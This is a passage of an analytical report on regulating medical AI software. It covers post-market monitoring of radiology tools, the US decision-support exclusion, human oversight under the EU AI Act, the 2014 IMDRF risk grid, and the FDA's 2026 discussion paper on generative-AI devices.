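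Comparing the software's output with the radiologist's report is much cheaper, but it can hide a decline. Suppose there are 1,000 cancers and, as before, radiologists miss 70% of those the software misses and dismiss 5% of its correct alarms.

| | Software's true sensitivity 90% | Software's true sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by both software and radiologist | 855 | 760 |
| Cancers found by radiologist alone | 30 | 60 |
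| Cancers the radiologist reports | 885 | 820 |
| Software's apparent sensitivity | 96.6% | 92.7% |

Suppose the software's sensitivity has fallen by ten points, but comparing its output with radiologists' reports shows a fall of only four. The more closely radiologists follow the software, the smaller the fall appears, so this comparison is least reliable where human review is weakest.

Monitoring also has to distinguish between kinds of drift, which is a change in conditions that makes software less accurate. Babic and colleagues describe two kinds. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example because a clinic starts to see older people. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Technical signals like those Vara's system tracks can reveal covariate shift quickly, but concept drift may show up only in patients' outcomes.

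Researchers also need enough cases to detect a decline in performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 250 cancers. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year and sees five cancers per 1,000 would take five years to collect them. Fifty such clinics together would take about five weeks, plus the time it takes for missed cancers to be found.

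A registry that pools data from many clinics can detect a faulty update that reaches all of them at once, but pooling can hide a local problem. If sensitivity falls by five percentage points at one of the 50 clinics, the pooled figure drops by only 0.1 points. The registry therefore needs to report results for each site and type of equipment, though it will still find local faults slowly.

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which it calls the first large-scale quality registry for monitoring AI performance. The registry compares sites with national benchmarks. In its comments on the petition, the college wanted the FDA to require exempted products to work with such a registry and to limit their sale to sites that take part. The college has an interest in that proposal because it named its own registry as an example. It cited no results showing that Assess-AI had detected a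 decline in any product's performance.

The most useful results from linked records still come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, whose data Fenton and Lehman used. These results show that monitoring through linked records is possible and can contradict the evidence behind a product's approval. But it can be slow when it depends on research projects. Fenton's first study appeared nine years after the FDA approved ImageChecker.

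Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the results. A maker knows which version each clinic uses but rarely learns what happened to the patients. A clinic can follow up on its own patients but cannot easily tell whether other clinics have the same problem. The FDA can order surveillance or seek a recall, but it does not routinely receive either set of data. It has described its own surveillance mechanisms as "inadequate", according to a 2024 Government Accountability Office report cited in STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026).

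The RSNA wants makers and users to report changes in performance directly to the FDA, and wants change control plans to become mandatory. Direct reports would help, but a clinic can report only the problems it notices. Clinics receive no dedicated payment for checking or monitoring software, according to the American College of Radiology. Large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, but small practices will mostly have to rely on the maker's assurances.

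## Laws that rely on human review and proposals to grade autonomy

Two laws rely on people to catch AI errors as they happen, whereas surveillance looks for errors after they have reached patients. United States law exempts some software from device regulation because a clinician can check its advice. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it.

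### Decision-support software that is not a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support, which helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

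1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

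The first criterion keeps imaging software under device regulation, so a program that checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia is a device however well it explains its result. A program might fall outside device regulation if it instead uses the radiologist's written findings and the patient's age and breathing rate to recommend an antibiotic from a published guideline.

The fourth criterion relies on human review, but it covers only what the maker intends and what the clinician can check. FDA guidance recommends that makers describe the software's logic, data and limitations in plain language. The statute does not require evidence that clinicians read this description or that it helps them reject bad advice. A maker that believes its software meets all four criteria can sell it without submitting anything to the FDA.

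Congress added two safeguards. The FDA can bring a type of software back under device regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must also report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. Neither safeguard requires a maker to measure how well clinicians review its product's advice.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exclusion. The 2022 version had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, partly because clinicians may be more prone to automation bias when they see one answer rather than a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exclusion's other criteria. The American Hospital Association has asked the agency to make this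 flexibility permanent.

The change makes practical sense because adding unsuitable options to a list does not help a clinician. But the maker decides when only one option is appropriate, and if it decides wrongly, the clinician sees no alternative that might prompt them to reconsider.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Makers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

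The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. A separate article requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

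Article 14 requires human oversight, which can include reviewing individual results but does not require a person to check every one. A screening programme that let software clear mammograms might comply if staff monitored the software's performance and could return the whole site to having people read every mammogram.

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which is true of nearly all diagnostic software in Europe. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the device regulation would stop these requirements from applying directly to medical devices and let the Commission add similar ones to device law.

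The AI Act requires more evidence than the American exclusion. A maker's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures its system needs, and a notified body can examine it. But the Act does not expressly require a test of how many errors the overseers catch. A maker could describe a clear display, a training course and an override button without measuring whether doctors use the button at the right times. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who had studied the software's accuracy still misjudged its predictions.

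### The international framework of 2014

Grading is an alternative to dividing software into assistive and autonomous. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes the FDA and European regulators, published an influential scheme in 2014. It sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how significant the software's information is to the healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is.

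| Patient's condition | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software drives clinical management if it aids a diagnosis, helps with triage or identifies early signs of disease. It informs clinical management if it only gathers information or sets out options. The framework's examples of category IV include image analysis that distinguishes between types of acute stroke so that doctors can choose a treatment quickly.

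If the maker offered the same analysis as an aid to the doctor's own diagnosis, it would drop to category III, even though the algorithm and the patients would be identical. The lower category assumes that the doctor contributes to the diagnosis, but the framework assigns it without requiring a test of that contribution.

European guidance has since matched a version of this grid to the device classes in Rule 11. Manufacturers in Europe can therefore see how changing the software's role might affect its class. The FDA's newer proposal does not yet make this possible.

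### The FDA's grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. These devices are harder to test than software that returns a fixed score because they accept open-ended questions, can answer the same question differently each time, and may change when another company updates the model they are built on.

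The paper is not guidance or draft guidance. According to the FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper proposes no change of policy and does not set expectations for evidence in future applications. The FDA also left open whether the paper's ideas would require new legal powers.

Like the 2014 framework, the paper grades software on two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on the activity axis:

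- **Non-directive information**, such as a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a health professional's supervision**, where the action might be assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.
- **Fully autonomous action**, with no such supervision.

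The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust an insulin dose ranks high. This axis separates products that act with the same independence, since autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

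The FDA would judge a product by its behaviour more than by its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. A chatbot that begins with general information may end by telling a patient what to do, so the agency would consider how whole conversations are likely to develop. It would count too much caution as an error, as well as too little, because sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

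The user's expertise could also affect the grade, because review is less useful when the reviewer cannot tell whether the output is right. The FDA is considering whether a function is riskier if its users are patients, who may be less able to judge the output, and it raises a similar question about generalists using software in place of specialists. It may also rank measurements and laboratory results higher on the consequences axis, because users often cannot verify them.

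Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA links this concern to the independent-review criterion for decision-support software. However, the paper leaves that exclusion unchanged, and its grid does not exactly match the four statutory criteria.

### Benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation

The FDA suggests testing generative devices in somewhat the same way as doctors, who pass examinations and then work under supervision. Academic researchers had already proposed assessments of this kind, including a licensing scheme by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel that the FDA cites.

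The first stage, benchmarking, would put the device through many standardised tests without involving patients. According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten elements in four groups, and a maker would use only those that suit its device.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, communication |
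| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewordings, performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning several steps, noticing faulty tools, stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

The maker would have to test the finished device as users will encounter it, not just the underlying model. It would have to set its methods and pass marks in advance, and the experts grading the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA would require the same independence of a language model used as a grader. The agency warns that a model's training data may include public benchmarks, so a high score could reflect memorization more than clinical ability.

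In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that the two stages are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out, and that the new names may not clarify anything. Lenz also argues that pass marks should come from the requirements a maker sets when it designs a device, but that the FDA's paper does not explain how to write requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

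The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device in more realistic conditions. The paper describes five approaches, from least to most rigorous. The last column of the table below is an inference from each design.

| Approach | What happens | Does it show whether supervision works? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes information from past patients | Not by itself |
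| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its output does not affect care | No, because nobody acts on the output |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Only if a clinician supervises the device during the test |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | No, because their task is to look for errors |
| Prospective study | The device is used in patients' care, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes, if researchers record which errors clinicians correct |

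The FDA states that a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, which is sensible for many products. A shadow deployment can show how often a device is wrong in ordinary use without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But a maker could use one to confirm the performance of a supervised device without observing the supervision.

When a question put to a generative device has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A device could match the median clinician but fall short of the panel, because a panel can correct its members' mistakes. The agency has also asked how large such studies should be, since they may not have enough cases for the usual measures of effectiveness.

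### Less certainty before sale in return for monitoring

The most consequential question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker does more monitoring after sale. The agency had rejected a similar exchange in April when it refused Harrison.ai's petition, but the paper's approach would keep premarket review, leaving open only how much evidence the FDA should require.

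The FDA describes three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the underlying model. It also asks whether software agents could do some of this work, and how to divide responsibility among makers, clinicians and hospitals. Predetermined change control plans could cover some updates.

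Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a device in one group of patients. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also requires less spending before a maker has any revenue, so useful products may reach patients sooner.

This kind of monitoring finds common errors much more easily than rare ones. Suppose a device makes a dangerous recommendation in one of every 1,000 encounters. Clinicians who review 100 random encounters a month would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an example that month. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 3,000. If the device handles 100,000 encounters a month, about 100 patients will receive a dangerous recommendation each month. Reviewers could improve their odds by concentrating on high-risk encounters, but only if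 they can identify them.

The exchange also depends on the FDA's willingness and power to enforce it. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority, whereas the premarket ones seem to fit existing processes.

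Another difficulty is that a device maker may not control, or even know about, updates to a model supplied by another company. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to refer to in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

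### Objections and responses

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three gaps in the grid. The FDA does not explain which generative functions count as devices, attach a level of evidence to each part of the grid, or show how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

These gaps make the grid hard to apply. For example, software that drafts a radiology report for a radiologist to sign could count as information, because the radiologist writes the final version, or as supervised action, because the software assigns a diagnosis. Even if everyone agreed on its position in the grid, the maker still would not know whether the software needed a prospective study or could use the 510(k) route.

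Meanwhile, the FDA is deciding individual cases under existing rules. In December 2025 it gave 510(k) clearance to a narrow, clinician-supervised product from UpDoc that uses a language model. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Formal policy may take much longer. According to Covington, the FDA followed a 2019 discussion paper on AI with an action plan in 2021, but published key guidance only years later. An official told MedTech Dive that the new paper is also meant to inform future guidance.

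The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports using the two axes to manage risk and decide how much evidence to ask for, but does not want them to become an unofficial device classification system. It requests objective criteria and worked examples because makers might otherwise describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories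 instead of the risk.

The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which might suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. This caution is useful because a device could pass an examination in general medicine and still be poor at the one task a clinic uses it for.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their products' safety and performance because, the groups argue, makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an obvious interest in this position, but if makers are better placed than clinicians to judge a product, regulators have less reason to accept a clinician's review in place of the maker's testing.

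The AMA called for oversight based on risk. The American College of Radiology told its members it was preparing a response from radiology. The college and the device industry had already disagreed after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the college wanted the FDA to update its routes to market.

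### Whether a graded scale credits untested supervision

Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risks from medical devices, in which risk depends on the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, the activity axis represents probability, because people oversee more autonomous devices less, which makes errors more likely to cause harm.

That holds if everything else is equal, but two products are rarely equally accurate. Suppose a supervised device is wrong in 5% of cases and an autonomous one in 2%. The supervised device results in fewer errors only if clinicians catch more than 60% of its mistakes, and they must catch even more if they sometimes overrule correct outputs. In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers caught 38% of the cancers that the first reader, human or software, had missed. At that rate,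 errors would affect 3.1% of the supervised device's patients, yet it would still be in the safer position on the grid.

The Chamber wants to give human review more weight by having the consequences axis take account of "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between the output and the clinical action. Qualifications matter when the alternative is a patient who cannot judge the output at all. Among trained specialists, however, qualifications are a poor substitute for a test, since Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor specialisation predicted which radiologists benefited from software. Counting the reviewer on both axes would also risk crediting the same supervision twice, once for making the device less independent and again for making its errors less harmful.

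The FDA's paper contains the beginnings of a test. It includes automation bias among the things that benchmarking of communication should examine, so a maker might have to check whether its device presents weak advice too persuasively. DHInsights reports that the paper leaves open what roles clinicians, hospitals, makers and independent evaluators should play in evaluation. One useful approach would be to compare clinicians using the device with the device alone, and to record what the clinicians do when the device is wrong. The paper does not require this comparison for placing a device in the supervised category.
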